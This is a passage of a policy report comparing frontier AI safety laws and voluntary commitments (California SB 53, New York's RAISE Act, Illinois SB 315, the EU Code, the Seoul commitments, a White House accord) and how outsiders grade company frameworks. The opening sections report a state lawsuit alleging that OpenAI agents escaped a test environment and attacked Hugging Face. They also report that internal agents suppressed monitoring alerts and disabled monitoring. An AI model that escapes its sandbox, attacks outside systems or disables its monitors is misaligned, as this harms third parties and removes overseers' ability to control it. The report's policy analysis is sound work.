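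Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped.

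The complaint's title cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, and neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53 in reporting the suit. SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so the state can still sue under older statutes. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the alleged conduct. Those profits could far exceed SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

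The attack itself fits SB 53 badly. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that it fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, shows why:

| Type of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
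|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Would need more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased | The closest match, but it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the risk rose |

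In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The company had supported the bill only after the governor signed it. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that legislators had time to act on it.

A later episode comes closer to the last type in the table. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such use is different from a test designed to provoke this behaviour. If the agents acted deceptively and catastrophic risk materially increased, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records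 law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

The state could also use SB 53 in two ways that don't depend on the definition of an incident. First, it could argue that OpenAI broke its own governance framework. Six weeks before the attack, OpenAI wrote in that framework that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. OpenAI might reply that it did use such an environment and never promised that no model would escape, or that the framework didn't cover experimental models. Second, the state could argue that OpenAI misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight during testing. Under SB 53, OpenAI could defend those statements by showing that they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

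OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

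From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on what whistleblowers have told his office (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Both reports will be anonymised, so a reader may learn that a developer reported agents switching off its monitoring, but not which developer.

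## New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, but both require companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. California then passed two laws on auditors and outside verifiers. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump in which they also promised outside audits, but the accord is unenforceable.

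### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describe how the amendments moved the act towards California's law:

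| | New York before the amendments | New York's final act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a "large" developer | Based on computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who receives developers' safety reports | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

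New York requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover essentially the same subjects as California's, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security for model weights and internal governance. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul called the result "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. DLA Piper (2026) described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency and found them very similar apart from Illinois's audits.

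One difference in wording is useful to graders. California asks how a company "approaches" each subject, whereas New York asks it to describe "in detail how" it handles each one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Take the subject of outside assessment. OpenAI's governance framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which is probably enough in California. A grader using New York's wording could ask for more:

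1. Who are the outsiders, or how does the company choose them?
2. What do they assess?
3. At what point before or after release do they do it?
4. What does the company do with their findings?

OpenAI's sentence loosely addresses the first of the four questions and none of the others. But the grader would have written those questions, because "in detail" does not specify how much detail is enough. The Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to settle this.

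An early version of the bill, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, would have made grading easier because it required a company to state its commitments specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards would probably have failed that test. In the amendments, legislators repealed the whole article and replaced it with one closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

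The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is a "marked departure" from California's 15 days, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. A company operating in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline, at least for incidents that both laws cover. Graders can check whether a framework describes a process fast enough to meet it, for example with staff on call at weekends and a named person who can approve a report. They would need to see the reports to know whether the company met the deadline.

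Large developers must also file disclosure statements with the new office and help fund it, according to BillTrack50 (2026). This duty concerns the company's identity, not the quality of its safety work, so it adds nothing to a framework's score.

### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) 110 to 0, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

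Its list of what a framework must describe has the same ten subjects as California's, in the same order. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Large developers already need a framework under California's law, which reduces the effect of the delay.

Apart from the audits, three duties go beyond California's:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened.
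- The summaries of risk assessments published with each new model must be machine-readable, so that others can verify the company's claims more easily.
- From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, which includes its owners, and paying a fee.

The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed statements. That should help graders, who otherwise have to estimate a private company's revenue and computing power to work out whether these laws apply to it.

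Two other duties match California's. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must give staff who work on the risk of such incidents a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on its response. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

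### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the results. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking.

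Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended. The company still decides what its processes are intended to do. The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, which requires a company to have a framework on the ten subjects and follow it. That section does not specify how low thresholds or how strong safeguards should be.

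In the earlier invented example, one company applied stronger safeguards when a model broke into a simulated hospital network in half of its attempts, and a competitor applied them at 90%. Suppose each company releases four models in 2028. The first company tests three of them before release and the fourth nine days after, although its framework requires testing beforehand. The competitor tests all four on time. The competitor's best model succeeds in 80% of attempts, so it is released without stronger safeguards, as the company's framework allows.

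The auditor would report a deviation at the first company and compliance at the second, even though the second has released the more worrying model. The act requires recommendations on how the company can improve its processes "for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought the 90% line reckless could say so, but the act does not require that opinion.

Two parts of the audit come closer to judging quality. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The section of the act that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the competitor told the public that its model could not help criminals attack a hospital, the auditor would have to compare that claim with the 80% result. The company could defend a false statement only if the statement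 was reasonable and made in good faith.

Vague frameworks are a problem for auditors as well as graders. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test before release, but can hardly show that it broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures without first deciding what is appropriate. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to write vaguely, and a yearly audit therefore strengthens it.

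The audit report is the most useful part of the act for outsiders. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Graders could divide the clause on its contents into these items:

1. Does the report say whether the company substantially complied?
2. Does it describe each material deviation and the reason for it?
3. Does it assess the company's internal controls?
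4. Does it list the people who carried out the audit?
5. Does it disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them?
6. Does it explain the method and what information the auditor reviewed?
7. Did the lead auditor sign it?

A reader could answer all seven from the published copy, unless the company had redacted the relevant passage. A report could score seven out of seven and still describe a company that broke its framework repeatedly, so a grader should record deviations separately. Even so, such reports would be much better evidence than graders have used so far. In Seoul, companies promised to keep their own commitments, and outsiders have mostly had to trust that they did.

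The act has some weak points. It requires a company to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. It does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Under the clause on officials' access, they too receive a redacted copy, although another clause is written as if they may hold an unredacted one. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

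The act also has an unusual provision that could make federal guidance binding. State officials are to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict as the act on incident reporting and audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow a designated federal text instead of the Illinois act. A developer that does so violates Illinois law if it fails to meet that text, even if the text is not binding under federal law. A grader would have to use the federal text to judge that company's compliance.

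### California's laws on auditors and verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, including one on AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 53 does not require audits, so AB 1405 applies when a company chooses to have one or a future law requires it.

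To register, auditors provide details such as their business name, certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency publishes these with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require auditors to pass an examination. It does regulate their independence:

- They may not audit controls that they designed or operated themselves.
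- They may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules are exempt from these.

As in the Illinois audit, the auditor must report whether the company "implemented and adhered to" its internal safety standards. The report must also describe gaps in the evidence or access, so a reader can tell how much the auditor could not check. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, which need not publish it.

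Graders could turn the 12-month rule into one clear item on whether anyone on the audit team recently worked at the company on the matters under audit. They could not answer it from a Californian report alone, because California does not require the report to name the team. Illinois does, so from 2028 a grader could take the names from an Illinois report, if the company had not redacted them, and check the auditors' careers against California's rule. An audit team that failed this check would not necessarily have breached either law, but the failure would be a good reason to trust the report less.

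Outside groups that grade frameworks for their own publications probably do not have to register, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". A group might have to register if an investor paid it to check a company's compliance with SB 53.

SB 813, the other law, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the criteria for designation, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

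Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the arrangement a voluntary framework. A company may still want an assessment because an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI.

Under an earlier draft, as the California State Assembly described it, a new commission would have published minimum standards for meeting California's legal requirements and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went substantially beyond them. Graders could have used the advanced standards as an official measure of the quality of a company's safety work, which none of the state laws provides. Legislators removed both sets of standards, and the final law sets criteria for the assessors instead.

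SB 813 therefore offers almost no items for grading a company's framework. Designated organisations must submit yearly reports summarising their standards and methods, and graders may be able to borrow from those. An organisation's first report is not due until at least 12 months after its designation.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The laws' dates suggest a later start, because Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and California's registry in 2029.

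### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

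The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
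4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording describes the July attack on Hugging Face more directly than SB 53's definition of an incident does.

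Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, and agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. They did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

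Graders can split the third layer into items, but Illinois's act shows how much the accord leaves out:

| Item | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor assesses the company | Every year from 2028 | Promised, with no date or frequency |
| The auditor is independent | No financial interest, and no pay tied to results | "Independent", with no definition |
| The auditor has enough access | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | No terms |
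| The auditor reports its findings | Seven required contents | Reports to the board committee |
| The public can read the report | A redacted copy within 30 days | No promise |

A grader could check the first item if a company announced its auditor. For the rest, the grader would have to rely on what each company chose to publish or use outside definitions. A company that hired an evaluator once, showed the results to its board and published nothing would have met its commitments.

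The fourth layer is easier to check, because companies usually publish the membership of their board committees. A grader could ask whether the committee exists, whether all its members are independent directors, and whether its written duties include receiving the external auditor's reports. With these questions, a grader could detect a real change at a company such as Meta, whose framework in late 2025 left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team.

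The accord left state law in place. On 16 November, seven weeks after Brockman signed it, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the signing, Trump issued an executive order directing officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. A definition alone would not make the accord enforceable, but Congress would need one to write the four layers into law. Illinois officials could not accept the accord in its current form as a substitute for the state's own rules, because it does not require companies to report incidents.

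## How the required elements changed from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and July 2026, governments went from suggesting safety practices to requiring some of them by law. The list of practices changed along the way, and some of the most demanding ones never reached the statutes. The table below compares six texts on twelve elements, using four marks:

- "Required" means that a company must do it, either by law or to keep a promise it has signed.
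- "Encouraged" means that officials or drafters recommend it or give it as an example, and a company may decline.
- "To be described" means that a company must explain its approach but can choose what the approach is.
- "Absent" means that nothing in the text covers it.

| Element | UK guide, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California, 2025 | New York, 2026 | Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
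| Thresholds | Encouraged | Required | Required | To be described | To be described | To be described |
| Mitigations tied to thresholds | Encouraged | To be described | Required | To be described | To be described | To be described |
| Stopping if mitigations fail | Encouraged | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weight security | Encouraged | Required | Required | To be described | To be described | To be described |
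| Third-party assessment | Encouraged | To be described | Required, with exceptions | To be described | To be described | Required (yearly audit) |
| Incident reporting | Encouraged | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Other reports to government | Encouraged | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Internal governance | Encouraged | Required | Required | To be described | To be described | To be described |
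| Internal use of models | Encouraged | Absent | Required | To be described | To be described | To be described |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Encouraged | Required | Absent | Required |
| Training-data controls | Encouraged | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Content labelling | Encouraged | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are close calls. The Seoul signatories affirmed external red teaming in their preamble, but their numbered commitment is only to explain what part outsiders play. The EU Code requires companies to check training data for signs of tampering, but lists filtering out dangerous material only as an example of a possible safeguard. The Code also mentions watermarks, but as a way for a company to monitor its model after release, not as a label for the public. Illinois requires an audit of the company's compliance,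 but only a description of its approach to outside tests of the models themselves.

Signatories to the EU Code took on nine of the twelve elements as firm commitments. California requires three and asks companies to describe six more. The descriptions have some force because a company that departs from its own published framework can face a penalty, but the company decides how much to promise in that framework.

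Two documents with the same mark can also differ greatly in what they require. The Seoul signatories promised to invest in weight security and explain their controls, while the EU signatories must implement a long list of specific measures or equivalent alternatives.

### From nine areas to severe risks

Only one of the nine areas in the UK government's guide, responsible capability scaling, corresponds closely to a safety framework. In Seoul, companies promised frameworks "focused on severe risks" and put most of the other subjects in the preamble. Content labelling is among them, but with a narrower scope. UK officials had suggested research on marking AI-generated text, photos and videos, while the promise in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text covers only audio and visual content.

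Legislators in the three states left out labelling and training data. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about the data they used, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company whose safety framework omits training data may therefore have covered it elsewhere.

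A narrower list suits graders in some ways. In the 2023 Cambridge scores, a company could earn as many points for exploring a database of AI-generated content as for preparing to pause. The ten subjects that a Californian framework covers include neither, so a grader who uses that list stops rewarding the database, but also the pause plan.

The EU did not narrow the risks in the same way. When signatories look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, they must draw on a list of examples that includes privacy, discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They then decide which of these are systemic for their model.

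American legislators chose a much shorter list. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts on frontier AI up to June 2026. In that comparison, all the state bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California added loss of control in SB 53, and New York and Illinois later did the same. Legislators also lowered the death threshold for a catastrophe from 100 in earlier bills to 50, but raised the damage threshold from $500 million in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, to $1 billion.

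The state laws also apply to fewer models. Using estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It concluded that the Californian criteria would cover only xAI and OpenAI. This list is probably incomplete, because it omits Anthropic, which has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

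### Stopping

Some demands softened as legal force grew, most clearly the demand that companies promise to stop if the risks are too high. In 2023 UK officials suggested that a company commit in advance to proceed only if specific mitigations were in place. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. Signatories to the EU Code promised to develop, sell or use a model only if they judged its risks acceptable. None of the three state laws has an equivalent.

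Suppose a company finds that its new model could help novices make a biological weapon and that its safeguards fail in one attempt out of five (an invented figure), but releases the model anyway.

- Under the Seoul commitments, it has probably broken its promise, but nobody can penalise it.
- Under the EU Code, it has broken a commitment unless it can justify the risk as acceptable, and the Commission can restrict the model's access to the market.
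- Under the state laws, the release is lawful if the company's own framework permits it. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, so the public may at least learn about the danger.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

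CSIS cites Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model as an example of such care. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul pledge but notes that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

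That has changed somewhat. In June the US government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos for non-US citizens, and since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model in the EU. But the US directive governed who could use the model, and it did not come from any of the texts in the table.

### The CSIS comparison

CSIS compared nine texts, which were six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. It did not include the UK guide. It found four duties in all nine texts: to have a safety framework, to publish it at least in part, to assess risks and to mitigate them. The texts differed much more on which companies, models and harms they covered.

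Its main finding about the American bills is that modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. As bills moved through the legislatures, they lost their most controversial provisions and grew more alike:

- *Full shutdown.* SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this.
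- *Duties on suppliers of computing power.* SB 1047 would have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters as well as to model developers. The later laws do not.
- *A ban on releasing high-risk models.* An early version of New York's RAISE Act had one, and legislators removed it.
- *Compulsory outside assessment.* Legislators added this to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. They also removed it from the RAISE Act, but Illinois kept it.
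- *Whistleblower protection.* This disappeared from the RAISE Act, as MultiState also notes, but stayed in the laws of California and Illinois.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards the less controversial version that California had settled on. Governor Newsom had encouraged this by describing the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*.

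The evidence for the main finding is limited. Only one of the six state bills, SB 1047, failed outright, when the governor vetoed it after the legislature had passed it. The Massachusetts bill is modest but had not passed by June 2026. Illinois is the clearest exception, because its bill passed almost unopposed even though it requires yearly audits, which are among the heaviest duties in any of these texts. The evidence is strongest for duties to withhold or shut down a model, which legislators proposed in two states and no state adopted.

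In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that CSIS says has the same core elements as the state bills. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, graders might no longer be able to use the state laws as current standards, but the federal law would probably require similar elements.

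CSIS regards the duties common to all the texts as a minimum the various parties could accept, and doubts they will be enough in the long term.

### Incident reporting and internal use

Requirements on incident reporting and the internal use of models came late, but neither idea was new. In 2023 UK officials suggested that companies report "security or safety incidents or near-misses" to government, including incidents with models they had not deployed. The Seoul signatories made no commitment on incident reporting. The EU Code then included it and set deadlines, and California made it law two months later.

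When incident reporting returned as a duty, it was narrower than what the UK had suggested. The UK wording covers any incident in which a system, "deployed or not", causes substantial harm or comes close, so OpenAI would have reported the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under it. That attack does not fit well within SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the EU Code, a company may have to reassess its framework or update its report on the model after a near miss, but a near miss does not start the deadline for an incident report.

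The reporting deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. In New York, the governor's signing memorandum gave companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The EU deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

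Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen a model's weights. On 11 March it concludes that the thieves used the model in an attack that injured people.

- The EU report on the theft is due by 6 March.
- On the memorandum's wording, the New York report is due by 14 March.
- California's 15 days run until 26 March.

The EU's five-day deadline therefore produces an earlier report than New York's three-day one. Illinois gives a company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it gains less by delaying a formal conclusion. CSIS lists Illinois among the states that allow 15 days, which does not match the act.

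UK officials counted internal use as a form of deployment that might need its own safeguards, but the later Seoul text has no commitment on it. The EU Code defines "use" to include use by the company itself, so its commitment to proceed only if the risks are acceptable also covers models the company never releases.

The timing of the Code's checks weakens that protection. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to run the full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. Until then, the company may rely on quick tests at points it chooses, unless those tests give it reason to do more. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months to write code or train other models before the AI Office receives a report on it.

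California addressed internal use more directly. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state may therefore learn of a danger before the model is released. The law does not specify what the assessments should include, so a developer could meet the schedule with careless ones.

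### Reports and outside checks

Reports to government now come later in a model's life than UK officials had wanted. The officials suggested that a company tell the government about a model before training it, explain why the training run would not create unacceptable risk, give updates during training, and report again at release. None of the five later texts requires a justification before training. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the company's reasons for accepting the risk when the model goes on the market. By then the company has already paid for the training and has a strong reason to release.

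Outside checks changed in what they examine. The independent evaluators in the UK guide and the EU Code test what a model can do, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Both are useful, but a company could pass its audit without any outside test of its most dangerous model. A grader who gives one point for "third-party assessment" would treat the two checks as equivalent.

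### The threshold in six wordings

The threshold appears in all six texts, but its meaning changed twice.

UK officials wrote about thresholds that limit "the level of risk accepted", measured with the company's existing safeguards in place. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which starts from the risk before safeguards are taken into account. The EU drafters then required threshold tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" rather than risk, although companies may add risk estimates.

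For example, a company might set its threshold at 10 successes in 20 simulated break-ins, and its model might succeed 12 times without safeguards and twice with them (the numbers are invented). Under the British approach, the model is below the threshold because the safeguards have reduced the risk. Under the EU's Code, it has reached the tier, and the company must show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. If someone later finds a way around the safeguards, a company following the British approach has to notice that its model has crossed the threshold, whereas one following the Code has already recorded this.

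The requirement for precise thresholds also became looser. UK officials wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The Seoul signatories agreed only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached one. The EU drafters required the tiers to be measurable.

California kept the focus on capabilities but dropped the requirement that thresholds be measurable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the duty as "greater transparency in defining and assessing" thresholds. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, both states' laws require frameworks to explain the developer's approach to setting thresholds. New York also requires the explanation to be detailed. Illinois copied California's list, and from 2028 an auditor will check whether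 companies follow their frameworks. A threshold such as "significantly improves a user's ability to carry out cyberattacks" would probably be enough in California, although the British officials had used almost the same phrase as an example of an aim that still needed testable observations.

Outsiders' influence over the thresholds also declined. The UK guide encouraged companies to consult governments and other outsiders when setting thresholds, and the Seoul signatories promised to take input from trusted actors. EU signatories only have to describe whether outside input affects their decisions to proceed, though the AI Office can challenge the result. The state laws leave the choice of threshold to the company.

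A company's 2023 and 2026 scores for thresholds are therefore not comparable. Its score could have risen from partial to full marks with no change to its framework, because the later text requires less.

### One framework, different verdicts

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a good test because the company wrote it for both California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI also signed the Seoul commitments.

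| What the framework contains | California's SB 53 | Seoul commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but no explicit promise to halt development | Passes, since the law requires neither | Half met | Half met |
| "Appropriate" safeguards, not attached to particular risk tiers | Passes | Doubtful, since the company should explain how safeguards will keep risk within its thresholds | Falls short, since the framework should outline the safeguards for each tier |
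| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts | Passes | Passes | Falls short, unless an exception applies |
| Processes cover internal use only "in some cases" | Probably passes | Passes, since the text has no item on it | Falls short |

A grader could correctly give OpenAI full marks on all four rows using California's list, but on none of them using the Code.

The EU column is the least certain of the three. The document counts only as a summary under the Code, and the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may attach safeguards to each tier or commit the company to outside tests. A grader applying the Seoul commitments would also have to decide whether to count OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which is firmer about stopping development.

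A framework written to the Seoul text can fall short of California's law. A company might have used only that text to write its framework in early 2025, setting clear thresholds and firmly promising to stop development if its safeguards fail. The framework would omit incident response and internal use of the company's models, because the Seoul text has no commitments on either. If the company is a large developer and has not changed the document since, it has been in breach of California's law since 1 January 2026. A competitor that promises never to stop for any reason could comply, provided it describes its approach to all ten subjects.

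## How a text that binds nobody becomes a grading standard

Governments appointed nobody to publish scores against the UK guide, the Seoul commitments or the EU Code. Outsiders took on that work themselves, and the texts came to serve as standards in roughly five steps:

1. *A government publishes a list.* In October 2023 UK officials offered a menu of practices in nine areas.
2. *Outsiders split it into items and score companies.* Within four days, the Cambridge group had scored six companies on 42 practices from the guide.
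3. *The scores spread.* MIRI quoted the Cambridge ranking the day before the summit, and Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's grades in 2026.
4. *Companies cite the list.* Google DeepMind answered its critics by saying that it was keeping its Seoul promises, and OpenAI presents its governance framework as the public summary that the EU Code calls for.
5. *A later text repeats it.* The Seoul signatories affirmed the eight practices from the White House commitments, and Illinois copied California's ten subjects.

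No single text has clearly gone through all five steps. For example, officials never updated the UK guide. But the same government co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months later, so it is probably no coincidence that the guide and the summit's text both cover thresholds and pausing.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a similar cycle without graders. Companies work out how to meet a voluntary goal, the methods that work become best practice, and legislators can make them binding if too few companies follow them. Graders add to this by showing which companies are not following these practices. The Cambridge researchers used their scores this way when they argued for regulation. But not every item completes the cycle, since the promise to stop appears in the Seoul commitments and the EU Code but in none of the state laws.

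Since January 2026, a large developer has also been able to make a voluntary text binding on itself. California's SB 53 requires it to describe how it builds outside standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and then to comply with that framework. If a developer writes that it will follow the Seoul pledge on pausing, then releases a model whose risk it knows to be above its own threshold, the Attorney General can enforce the framework even though nobody can enforce the pledge itself.

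Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that states differ in the legal weight they give to voluntary standards. Texas offers a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. California and New York require large developers only to disclose how they use outside standards. The pending frontier-model bills that Fryc compared name no particular standard, which leaves companies, and eventually courts, to decide which texts count.

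### Why graders choose official lists

A government list is convenient, and its official authority makes its criteria hard to dismiss. Alaga and colleagues concede that their rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns what to improve but not how. Ideally, they would have more than 20 experts apply it, but such experts are scarce. A grader using the EU Code can point to a specific gap, such as a company giving testers fewer than 20 business days.

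An official list also protects graders from the suspicion that they chose criteria to suit a conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on whether they answered its own survey. xAI didn't answer in 2026, and could object that the institute was grading companies on their cooperation with the institute. It would be hard to make that objection to a grade based on a promise xAI made in Seoul.

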